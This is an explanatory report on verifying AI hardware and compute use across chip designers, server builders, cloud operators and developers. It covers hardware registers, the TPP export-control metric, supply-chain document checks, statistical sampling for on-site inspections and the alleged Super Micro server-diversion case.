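# Auditing AI hardware and compute use across several suppliers and operators

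## Who supplies, runs and uses the hardware, and what must be verified

In AI policy, "compute" means the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train or run a model. Compute accounting means recording how much compute a stock of hardware supplied, for whom and for what, and checking that the record is complete. An audit of AI hardware first establishes what machines exist, then does this accounting.

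Researchers who study AI agreements settled on compute largely because it is easier to count than the other inputs. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) takes thousands of specialised processors, which few firms make and which fill large buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's AI projects, argues that electricity has too many other uses for a power bill to be good evidence about AI. Data and algorithms, it adds, take up so little physical space that an inspector could hardly find them by looking.

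Counting gets harder when the hardware belongs to several firms. One developer may use three or four processor designs in data centers run by half a dozen companies, and none of them has any particular reason to know what the others supplied.

### The hardware and its units

An accelerator, which many papers call an "AI chip", is a processor for AI workloads, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or AMD, a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google, or Amazon's Trainium. A server is a single computer with several accelerators, plus ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A rack is a cabinet of servers. Fast network links join racks into a cluster, which can work on a single job. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. Baker and colleagues also use "cluster" for accelerators at many separate sites, as long as a single entity controls them.

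FLOP stands for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measure work done, and FLOP per second measure speed. The designer of an accelerator publishes a peak speed, which the arithmetic units would reach if they never had to wait. In practice they wait for data from memory and for results from other accelerators, and utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. (The peak also depends on the number format, since shorter numbers go through faster, so a peak figure without its format is incomplete.)

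An accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy. At 40% utilisation, an accelerator with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second does 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour. At 10% it does a quarter of that, but the customer's bill is the same. An auditor can therefore easily get accelerator-hours from invoices, but needs a further measurement or an assumption to work out FLOP.

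### The parties and their records

Designing and making one accelerator can involve three firms. Broadcom co-designs Google's TPUs and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Other suppliers provide memory and network equipment. A server builder assembles the parts, and a distributor may resell the machines. The operator that installs and runs them may be a large cloud company or a "neocloud", a cloud provider that specialises in renting accelerators. A reseller may buy capacity from an operator and rent it out. The last firm in the chain is the developer, which trains or deploys the model.

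The table gives the records that each party would ordinarily hold. Firms differ, and not every firm will have all of them.

| Party | Records it ordinarily holds | What it cannot see from them |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designer | Specifications, serial numbers, first buyers, warranty returns | Where a part went after its first sale, and what ran on it |
| Memory and network suppliers | Part numbers, shipments to server builders | Which machine a part ended up in |
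| Server builder | Which numbered parts went into which machine, factory tests, shipping address | Later part swaps, and often the final user |
| Distributor | Orders, invoices, delivery addresses, export papers | Whether the buyer kept the machines at that address |
| Operator | Inventory, allocation logs, bills, power and utilisation readings, repair tickets | The customer's purpose, and any hardware the customer uses elsewhere |
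| Reseller of capacity | Contracts and invoices on both sides | The physical machines, and usually the workload |
| Developer | Job schedules, training logs, its own total across all operators | The true identity and condition of rented machines |
| Verifier | Whatever the others hand over, plus its own measurements | Everything else |

The operator is the party in this chain best placed to show how compute is used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) points out that cloud companies already collect technical data on large workloads for billing, managing resources and tracking whether they met their service commitments. An operator could probably use these data to distinguish a large training run from large-scale use of a finished model, and to estimate how much compute each consumed, without reading the customer's code. To protect confidentiality, Heim and colleagues want regulators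 to keep to high-level information of this sort. They also argue that a technology company that runs its own clusters should not escape scrutiny by labelling the work "internal". This matters for a firm like Google, which designs accelerators, operates data centres and develops models.

An operator's records cover only its own customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing cloud companies' allocation logs and bills. It concludes that the audits would probably need a platform on which the companies share information, because a customer could evade a limit by spreading work over several of them. Only the developer's own records show its total compute use, and the developer also has the strongest motive to understate it.

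### A developer with many suppliers

A single product can run on several kinds of hardware, as Anthropic's Claude models do. When it announced a purchase of TPU capacity in April, Anthropic (2026) said it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. By October, when it published the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it had added AMD GPUs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the capacity comes mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that deals with SpaceX total $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. Some counterparties have only a short record for a verifier to examine. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, describes a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra, which was then seven months old.

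Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners", according to a filing quoted in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. Software directs each workload to the accelerators where it will be most productive. An auditor therefore needs the scheduling logs to establish where a workload ran, because the contracts show only where it could have run.

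The division between operator and developer is also changing. Anthropic has begun to lease data-centre capacity for itself under a programme called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. According to Forlini, outside partners will secure the sites and power and manage the buildings. A verifier would have to find out who in that arrangement holds the inventory and the repair tickets.

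Financial disclosures are a poor substitute for those records. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives Anthropic's minimum commitments as $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of which went to serving customers. That split helps show what the compute was for, but converting dollars into FLOP requires the utilisation and the price of each type of accelerator-hour, which varies with the contract.

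The companies that rent accelerators to Anthropic also compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and may learn about its compute needs, Hindustan Times reports. A developer in this position has a commercial reason to resist any audit that shows operators more of its business.

OpenAI appears to be heading the same way. Mint, citing a Bloomberg report with an unnamed source, writes that the company intends to buy accelerators from Google, on terms not yet settled, and has announced plans to start using its own later in 2026.

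### An invented case

The following case and all its numbers are invented, because real contracts are too large and too private to work through. A developer rents two types of accelerators from three operators over 90 days.

| Operator | Accelerators rented | Type | Peak speed of each (FLOP per second) | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | X | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Direct |
| B | 8,000 | Y | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Direct |
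| C | 2,000, from a pool of 5,000 | X | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Through a reseller |

Operators A and B each know who the developer is, but neither knows about the other's contract. Operator C's customer is the reseller, so C's records may not name the developer. C also assigns whichever machines in the pool are free, so the 2,000 accelerators the developer uses may change from one day to the next.

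### What the verifier has to find out

A verifier needs to know what hardware exists and what it can do, where it is, how much it computed and for whom, and what the declarations omit. The verifier can check much of this by inspecting the hardware. Operator A claims 20,000 accelerators of type X, and an inspector can count the machines, test some of them and see whether they are in the building that A named. Past computation is harder to check, because once the 90 days are over, the evidence consists of logs, bills and meter readings, most of which the audited firms produced themselves. Omissions are harder still, because there is no entry to compare with other evidence.

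Baker and colleagues turn these questions into a framework. They borrow two terms from computer security. A "prover" tries to show that it complied, and a "verifier" checks. Organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute would first have to declare that ownership and use confidentially. They could declare ownership through a register of individual accelerators, which the framework does not strictly require but which makes checking easier. The verifier would then have three areas to check.

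- **Declared uses.** The prover may have lied about what it ran, or may have told the truth about work that broke the rules. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate subgoals, 1.A (the declaration is accurate) and 1.B (the declared work has the required properties).
- **Undeclared uses of known data centres.** Subgoal 2.A is to show that the declared clusters did no large-scale work beyond what the prover reported. If operator B listed its 8,000 accelerators correctly but they spent a month on a model that nobody mentioned, the failure would be here.
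- **Hidden hardware.** Subgoal 2.B is to show that there are no undeclared large clusters, whether at a secret site or in an unreported hall of a data centre that the verifier already knows.

If the verifier can establish all of these, every large-scale use of compute complied with the rules, because together they cover every possible violation. An audit of hardware and compute contributes to 1.A, 2.A and 2.B. Subgoal 1.B is mostly a different kind of work, since it involves testing models and inspecting training data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) later adopted the same division, offering a method for 1.A and 2.A and leaving 1.B to other work.

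Strong verification in one area does not make up for weak verification in another, because a prover with something to hide will choose the area where discovery is least likely. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the lowest of the chances for the separate areas. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, undeclared use of a known cluster 80% of the time and a hidden cluster 30% of the time, the regime as a whole would catch a violation about 30% of the time. Baker and colleagues note that a prover could instead commit a small violation in each area that together add up to a significant one. They propose a buffer, for example a threshold in each area at half the level that counts as a violation overall.

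The framework applies only to "large-scale" use, loosely defined as thousands of high-end accelerators over multiple months. In the invented case, the contracts with A and B clearly qualify. The 2,000 accelerators from C are near the lower limit, and a verifier who looked at each operator separately might reasonably leave them out.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that under an international agreement, large clusters would very likely be known and monitored, while small secret data centres might escape detection. It adds that violators would still want to use the monitored clusters, because most of the compute they could get would be there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more concerned about small sites because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many of them.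 They recommend tracking accelerators from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. For known hardware, they describe a method in which the data centre records what its accelerators did and the verifier confirms as much of the record as possible. The data centre then shows that too few unverified accelerator-hours remain for a violation. They call this argument non-trivial for most ways of classifying accelerator activity.

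When several firms share the work, the verifier may also have to decide which of them is responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report. An operator is likely to notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an outside verifier would, so failure to report it would be a sign of complicity. This inference is reasonable for operators A and B but much weaker for C, which deals with a reseller and may have seen nothing suspicious.

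### Who asks, and how much proof they need

Customers ask the narrowest version of these questions. The developer in the invented case wants to confirm that operator A provided 20,000 working accelerators of type X for 90 days. It can check this by running its own speed tests and comparing the bill with its job logs, and it doesn't need to know what else A owns.

An export authority wants to know who benefits from hardware that it allowed out of the country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, could check compliance with a condition such as a cap on the FLOP that a cloud company may supply to non-U.S. customers. Companies would report each customer's total twice a year, to the agency or to accredited auditors, with bills and utilisation records as support. A company that could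 not measure utilisation could estimate FLOP from billed accelerator-hours and a default assumption. This loose standard would be enough for a customer far below the cap, but it would do little to show whether one close to the cap had exceeded it.

Regulators whose rules apply above a compute threshold must do the same calculation, because they need to know whether a model exceeds the threshold. They have an advantage because they can demand documents and punish firms for false ones, and those firms usually have no government helping them deceive.

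A treaty partner cannot count on that. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with the resources of a state. They judge that most of the verification methods they survey need years of research before they can be used, although physical access to data centres can often replace the missing technology. Verification cannot provide certainty, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% credence as a level that a verifier might accept. If the three areas are independent, a verifier who is 90% sure about each is only about 73% sure that all three are clean (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To be 90% sure of the whole, it would need to be about 96.5% sure of each.

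*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a four-level scale of audit assurance. The top level would include short-notice inspections, attestation (signed statements from devices about their identity and firmware), destructive tests on sample hardware, and continuous monitoring that could detect active deception. The researchers who proposed the scale consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but visits require a lot of labour and don't cover the time between them.

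## Drawing up a register of the hardware that matters

An inspector who counts accelerators in a data centre needs a register to check them against. The register lists each piece of hardware with its identity, capability, owner, location and status. A visit without one can still be useful, because an inspector may find that a building is too small for the number of accelerators that should be in it, as Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. But only a list of serial numbers can show that a particular accelerator has gone missing.

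A data centre has too many parts to register them all. Accelerators come first because they do nearly all the arithmetic. They also cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so their owners already have reason to keep track of them.

### Rating an accelerator

Laptops and phones can run AI models too, so the register needs a cut-off. US export controls have a ready-made one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines total processing performance (TPP) as

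TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. Each one consists of a multiplication and an addition, hence the 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the designer's data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip works in several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts.

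The H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit figure of 1,979, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the values as zeros ("sparsity"). The bureau counts only the dense figure of 989, and a clerk filling in the register could easily enter the wrong one.

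A chip falls in the top control category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute), counting only those with modern non-planar transistors. The H100's die is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. Without a density test, a designer could stay under the TPP limit by selling smaller chips and letting the buyer combine them. A chip with a quarter of the H100's TPP and die area would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would remain in the category.

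The bureau exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. That may suit export policy, but a verifier who wants to know what a cluster can train should look at which chips are installed, however they were marketed.

The factory that makes a chip may not know how fast it is. Under the bureau's rule, chip factories and packaging firms that want to export an advanced logic chip must presume it belongs in the top category. An approved or authorised designer can rebut this by attesting to the chip's TPP and density. The factory or an approved packaging firm can also rebut it by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A customer's word alone does not rebut the presumption. A register could work the same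 way, listing every advanced chip until somebody in a position to know shows that it is too weak to matter.

An auditor can also use TPP to add up different types of accelerator. The Export Administration Regulations' *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, in the version current in August 2026, require licence applicants to sum the TPP of all the chips in each export item. If the peak speeds in the invented case are dense 16-bit figures, type X has a TPP of 16,000 and type Y 32,000, so operator A's 20,000 accelerators total 320 million and operator B's 8,000 total 256 million. If type Y's peak speed were an 8-bit figure, B's total would be 128 million.

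### What TPP leaves out

The H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same total processing performance (TPP), but their memory differs. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has 80 gigabytes that it can read at 3,350 gigabytes per second, and the H200 has 141 gigabytes that it can read at 4,800. To write text for one user, an accelerator has to read the whole model from memory for each token (roughly a word). With a 70-gigabyte model, the H100 could therefore produce at most about 48 tokens per second (3,350 ÷ 70), and the H200 about 69. Both produce far more text in total when they serve many users at once, but memory speed is often still the limit. Memory speed also matters for training, because developers now train models partly on text the models generate.

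The network can make an even larger difference. Accelerators that work on one training run have to exchange results at every step. In a hypothetical example, each accelerator computes for 4 seconds and then exchanges 40 gigabytes. The exchange takes 0.8 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, so the accelerator is computing 83% of the time. It takes 8 seconds over a link of 5 gigabytes per second, and the share falls to 33%. Two clusters that differ only in this link have the same TPP, but one trains 2.5 times as fast as the other. Real software narrows the gap by doing some of the exchange during the computation.

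The bureau's newer rules take some account of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of chip exports to China and Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory inside its package, and its peak power consumption at maximum TPP. Interconnect bandwidth is the combined two-way data rate of all the chip's inputs and outputs, except those to other chips in the same package.

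These are still measures of single chips. An interconnect figure gives the speed at which an accelerator could exchange data, but its actual speed also depends on the network cards and switches around it. So the register has to include more than accelerators, though it needn't treat every part the same way.

**High-bandwidth memory** consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. The accelerator's entry should record the capacity and speed of its installed stacks. Loose stacks are worth counting by shipment. Each model of accelerator needs a fixed number of them, so the memory makers' sales limit how many accelerators a designer can have produced. The bureau controls loose stacks separately if their bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and exempts those inside a package whose main function is processing. *New BIS License Type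 C71* (2024) announced a separate licence type for this memory, which should make shipments under it easier to identify.

**Network cards and switches** are numerous, and one more card seldom changes what a cluster can do. For most of them, it is enough to record the model and the number per server or cluster, and to include a diagram of how they connect the accelerators. Upgrading the switches should prompt a new entry for the cluster, even if the accelerators stay in place.

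**Pooled memory** sits in a separate box and serves several machines over a link. It needs its own entry listing the machines that can reach it, because otherwise each machine's owner could claim all of it or none. If an accelerator reads remote memory over its interconnect, the bureau counts the traffic as interconnect bandwidth, and any memory traffic not counted there must count as memory bandwidth. This rule is sensible because it covers all the traffic without requiring the auditor to count any of it twice.

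### What goes in an entry

The table gives the fields for one accelerator and the party best placed to supply each.

| Field | What it contains | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Serial and part number | The designer's number for this unit and this model | Designer |
| Cryptographic identity | The public half of a key whose secret half stays inside the device | Designer |
| Speed | Dense peak speed in each number format, and TPP | Designer, testing lab |
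| Memory and links | Memory capacity and bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth | Designer, testing lab |
| Board and server | Serial numbers of the board that carries it and the server around that | Server builder |
| Owner | The firm with legal title, which may be a lender or leasing company | Invoices, contracts |
| Operator and site | Who runs it, and in which building, hall and rack | Operator |
| Status | In transit, in storage, installed, in a pool, under repair, scrapped or lost | Operator |
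| Evidence | Who supplied each fact, and when | Keeper of the register |

The register needs two forms of identity because anybody can copy a serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and a cryptographic check of the running chip as confirmation. Auditors can check serial numbers while the hardware is in a crate, but the cryptographic check requires power and a connection.

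A verifier shouldn't have to rely on a supplier's marketing material for the speed and memory fields. Under the 2026 rule, an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to China or Macau before it leaves the United States. The laboratory chooses the sample itself and may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale. It confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are at or below the figures in the licence application. These upper limits address an export authority's concern that chips may be more powerful than declared. A customer paying for 20,000 accelerators would also need the laboratory to confirm minimum figures, because its concern is that the chips may be less powerful than declared.

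To fill in the board and server fields, the auditor needs the server builder's as-built record, a bill of materials that gives the serial numbers of the parts that went into each machine. A hardware bill of materials often describes a product design instead, in which case all servers of one model share the same list, with part numbers but no serial numbers.

A platform certificate can hold such a record in a signed file, using a format from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes standards for hardware security. The manufacturer states the machine's make and model and ties the statement to the security chip inside the machine. The certificate can also list components by type, maker and model, so a buyer can compare the list with what the machine reports on arrival. However, the standard makes both the component list and the serial numbers within it optional, so a valid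 certificate may show which firm built a server without identifying any of its accelerators. An operator that wants certificates to support a register has to ask for the serial numbers in its purchase contract. Even then, the certificate describes the machine as the manufacturer certified it, and it goes out of date the first time someone replaces a part, unless somebody issues an update.

### Following the hardware from seller to operator

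None of these records is sufficient alone, so the auditor compares them. How far the comparison gets depends mostly on how the operator bought the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald map the routes by which Nvidia's accelerators reach their users:

- **Direct sale.** Some customers buy from Nvidia itself. The designer's invoice names the final buyer.
- **Server builder.** Others buy complete machines from firms such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Nvidia's own invoice then stops at the builder, whose records have to supply the next step.
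- **Distributor and reseller.** There are only a few large distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to final customers and usually go through resellers, most of them small firms scattered around the world. An auditor may need records from four companies in as many countries to follow one server.

Hardware that crosses a border also has export papers. An auditor first checks whether the licence, purchase order, commercial invoice, electronic export filing and end-use statement agree on the parties, quantities and destination. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an application to export AI hardware has to include a purchase order, and the bureau generally limits the licence to the quantity on it, so the purchase order is a good document to check the others against. The auditor then compares these papers with the carrier's tracking data,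 the waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving log to see whether the goods went where the seller said.

Customs codes are less helpful, since the same headings cover ordinary computers and their parts. But EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% US import tariff that applies, within three of these headings, to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500 and a minimum memory bandwidth. Importers now need these figures to work out the duty, so they should have them on file.

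Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low. People can forge papers and hide buyers behind layers of companies, and they expect a moderately resourced opponent to be able to defeat the checks alone. Full tracing of every accelerator is not feasible either, so they propose following a random sample. There is also a gap in what the US government holds. Licence applications and export filings show how much hardware a buyer has received over the years, but not what it has now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only a special class of pre-approved data centres abroad must keep such logs and report twice a year. (For a US data centre that bought its machines at home, there may be no export papers at all.)

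Accelerators become harder to trace after resale partly because the earlier sellers have little duty to track them. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the accelerators. Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, so a seller can't escape liability by avoiding information. But if it sees no warning signs, its responsibility ends with the sale. Foreign resellers are themselves liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". The bureau can fine them on its own authority, while criminal cases go through the Department of Justice and may require extradition. To show a violation, though, investigators need company records and perhaps a visit abroad, which may be impractical unless the foreign government cooperates.

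The invented case, with invented numbers, shows what a comparison can reveal. Operator A's type X accelerators came through a server builder that puts eight in each server.

| Record | Type X accelerators |
|---|---|
| Designer's sales to the builder for A's order | 20,480 |
| Builder's as-built records | 20,320 in 2,540 servers, plus 160 loose spares |
| Delivery papers | 20,192 to A's data centre, 128 to another address |
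| Operator A's inventory | 20,000 rented to the developer, 192 in storage |

Operator A's inventory matches the deliveries to its data centre, so an auditor who looked only at A would find nothing wrong. But the designer sold 288 more accelerators than the data centre received. The builder can account for 160 of them by showing the auditor its spares. The other 128 left the builder in 16 servers and went to an address that A has not declared, so the auditor still needs an explanation for them.

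The auditor should also trace the operator's serial numbers back to the designer's. That would reveal accelerators that the designer never sold, or that it sold to someone else. The comparison has to be by serial number because two totals can match even if some of the units are different.

### Hardware that is already out of sight

A register that starts with this year's sales omits all the hardware sold earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a more drastic answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>.

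The states in the agreement would locate existing accelerators, consolidate them in monitored facilities, and track new ones as they leave the factories. They would find the existing ones through supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Sales records would presumably be the starting point, and the other methods would help find hardware that those records don't trace.

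Outside the monitored facilities, the draft prohibits any concentration of more than 16 "H100-equivalents", which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If TPP is used for the conversion, the limit is a total TPP of about 253,000. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. The limit therefore helps enforce the outright ban but does little to enforce the approval requirement.

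Consolidation makes the auditor's job simpler. An accelerator in an unexpected place may be legal under export controls, and the auditor has to reconstruct its history to find out. The draft treaty would make any large enough group of accelerators outside a monitored facility a violation, however they were bought. The 128 missing accelerators in the invented case would be about eight times the limit, although they are far too few to count as "large-scale" in the framework of Baker and colleagues. But the treaty would require very intrusive control of privately owned hardware, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

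### Who should keep the register

A supplier that designs the hardware could run the register. It assigns the serial numbers and installs the keys, so its list is complete from the first day. But the list covers only that supplier's products, and the supplier knows less about who owns them after each resale. Some designers also compete with the firms on the list. Google is one example, and other cloud companies would be unlikely to want to report their sites and purchases to it.

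An operator's register is the most up to date, since its technicians know what is in each rack and what broke yesterday, and the operator needs an inventory to run its business anyway. That may be enough for a commercial customer checking a contract, but the weakness for a regulator is that an operator can leave out hardware it wants to hide. Operators also keep records in different formats, so a server that changed hands could appear in two registers or in neither.

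A government can compel every supplier and operator to report, and can punish false entries. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which it could use to spot patterns of diversion and contradictions between reports. Ideally the registry would include re-exports from third countries, but the bureau would need help from foreign governments and firms to do this. They also describe the bureau as a small agency with outdated technology, and say its resources would remain inadequate even with the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. If the registry relied on the bureau's own staff to enter the data, it would soon be out of date.

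The best arrangement is probably a government register that the firms fill in. Designers would enter each accelerator when they make it, server builders would add the board and server, and operators would update the site and status. The seller and the buyer would each record every sale, so software could flag a false entry unless the other party had filed a matching one. Operators would see only their own entries, which deals with most of the commercial objection. This arrangement would not be enough for a treaty, because neither the United States nor China would accept a register that only the other controlled. Scher and colleagues want their proposed agreement to support independent verification by both countries, which would require at least two copies of the register, with each side free to check the entries against its own information.

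## Checking that the registered hardware is where it should be

In the invented case, the register lists 20,000 of operator A's accelerators as being in one data centre. Documents can't confirm that, because an accelerator's paperwork stays in order even after someone secretly removes it. A verifier has to inspect the hardware on site, have it sent in, or get a signal from it.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes five ways to check the hardware's location that could be in use within about a year. The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, with an added column for each method's main cost. A method can be rated "high" and still be possible to evade. They doubt that any method is impossible to evade, and they consider a check worth having if it makes evasion expensive enough.

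| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | High | Travel and skilled labour |
| Fixed cameras with a live feed | Fairly established | Medium | Moderate, mostly during installation | Cameras, secure connection, people to watch |
| Video walkthrough directed by the auditor | Fairly established | Medium | Moderate | Staff time on both sides |
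| Random return of named units | New | High | Moderate | Shipping, secure storage, spare units |
| Delay-based location | New | High | Low | Firmware and landmark servers |

### Visiting the data centre

Before a visit, operator A would send the inspector its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the visit. For exported hardware, it would add the licence and the end-use statement. In the data centre, the inspector counts the machines, reads the serial numbers of a random sample, and compares them with the register and the operator's own equipment database. Photographs stamped with the time and place are kept on file with screenshots of the inventory. The final report lists each discrepancy and the operator's explanation.

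The inspector should draw the sample from the register on the day of the visit and ask to see those particular units. An operator that knew the sample a week ahead could make sure those units were present, and a guide who chose the route could show the inspector only units that were present.

Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports because of the labour involved. Visits are also the most intrusive of the five methods. The inspector walks through halls that other customers may share, and reading the serial number on an accelerator can require shutting down and opening the server, which would interrupt any training run on it. Signs of trouble include a serial number that appears twice or is missing from its rack, a label that someone has lifted, a machine that won't start, and a guide whose name is not on the list.

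### How many units to check

If each check takes five minutes (an assumption), all 20,000 would take one inspector 1,667 hours, most of a working year. A random sample is much cheaper. Suppose that *k* of the *N* registered units are missing and the inspector checks *n*. Each missing unit has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

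If 1% of operator A's accelerators are missing, *k* is 200, and 300 checks, which take 25 hours of work, have a probability of 1 − 0.985<sup>200</sup>, or about 95%, of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are missing, *k* is 20, and the probability falls to about 26%. Raising it to 95% would take about 2,800 checks, or nearly six weeks of work.

Whether the extra weeks are worthwhile depends on the purpose of the audit. At 40% utilisation, 20 accelerators of type X would do about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 90 days. An export authority with large smuggling rings to pursue might accept that. But that much compute is about six times the level at which the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run.

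The inspector is also more likely to detect missing servers if the checks are spread across more of them. In the invented case each server holds eight accelerators, and thieves or smugglers would probably take whole servers, so the 200 missing units might be 25 servers out of 2,500. Checking all eight accelerators in each of 38 servers takes 304 checks but gives only about a 32% chance of finding at least one of the 25 missing servers. Checking one accelerator in each of 300 servers raises the chance to about 96%, but it disturbs about eight times as many machines.

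### Replicas and the Super Micro case

These figures assume that checking a sample always reveals any missing unit in it. This holds if the unit's slot is empty, but may not if the slot contains a replica.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement quoted an official who described "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* describes the alleged scheme, in which a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled them in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while thousands of non-working replicas took their place at the buyer's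 sites.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment describes replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and a defendant who posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Prosecutors say the inspectors were from the compliance team of Super Micro, the company that had made the sale.

The case is still open, and no trial has tested the detailed allegations about the replicas. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

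Replicas would make sampling less likely to reveal missing units. Suppose they fill all 200 empty places at operator A, and an inspector who checks a replica's label detects it only one time in five. The chance that a given missing unit is sampled and its replica detected falls from 0.015 to 0.003. The chance of detecting at least one replica is then 1 − 0.997<sup>200</sup>, or about 45%. The inspector would need almost 1,500 label checks to get back to 95%.

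Even 45% is probably too high, because the calculation assumes each look is independent. Replicas from one workshop probably share flaws, so an inspector who accepts the first will tend to accept the rest. In the extreme case, an inspector recognises either all of them or none, so more label checks cannot raise the probability above 20%.

Improving each check therefore helps more than enlarging the sample. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, check the labels for tampering, and compare the guides' credentials with the names sent in advance. The most convincing test is the cryptographic check of a running accelerator, because a dummy box with a label cannot pass it.

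### Inspecting by camera

Auditors can avoid most travel by inspecting the hardware over live video. In one version, the operator installs fixed cameras, and the auditor watches over an encrypted connection that the auditor controls. Each camera stamps its footage with the time and place, and a certificate in its hardware shows which camera the footage came from. Each camera is also in view of at least one other, which would record anyone covering or moving it.

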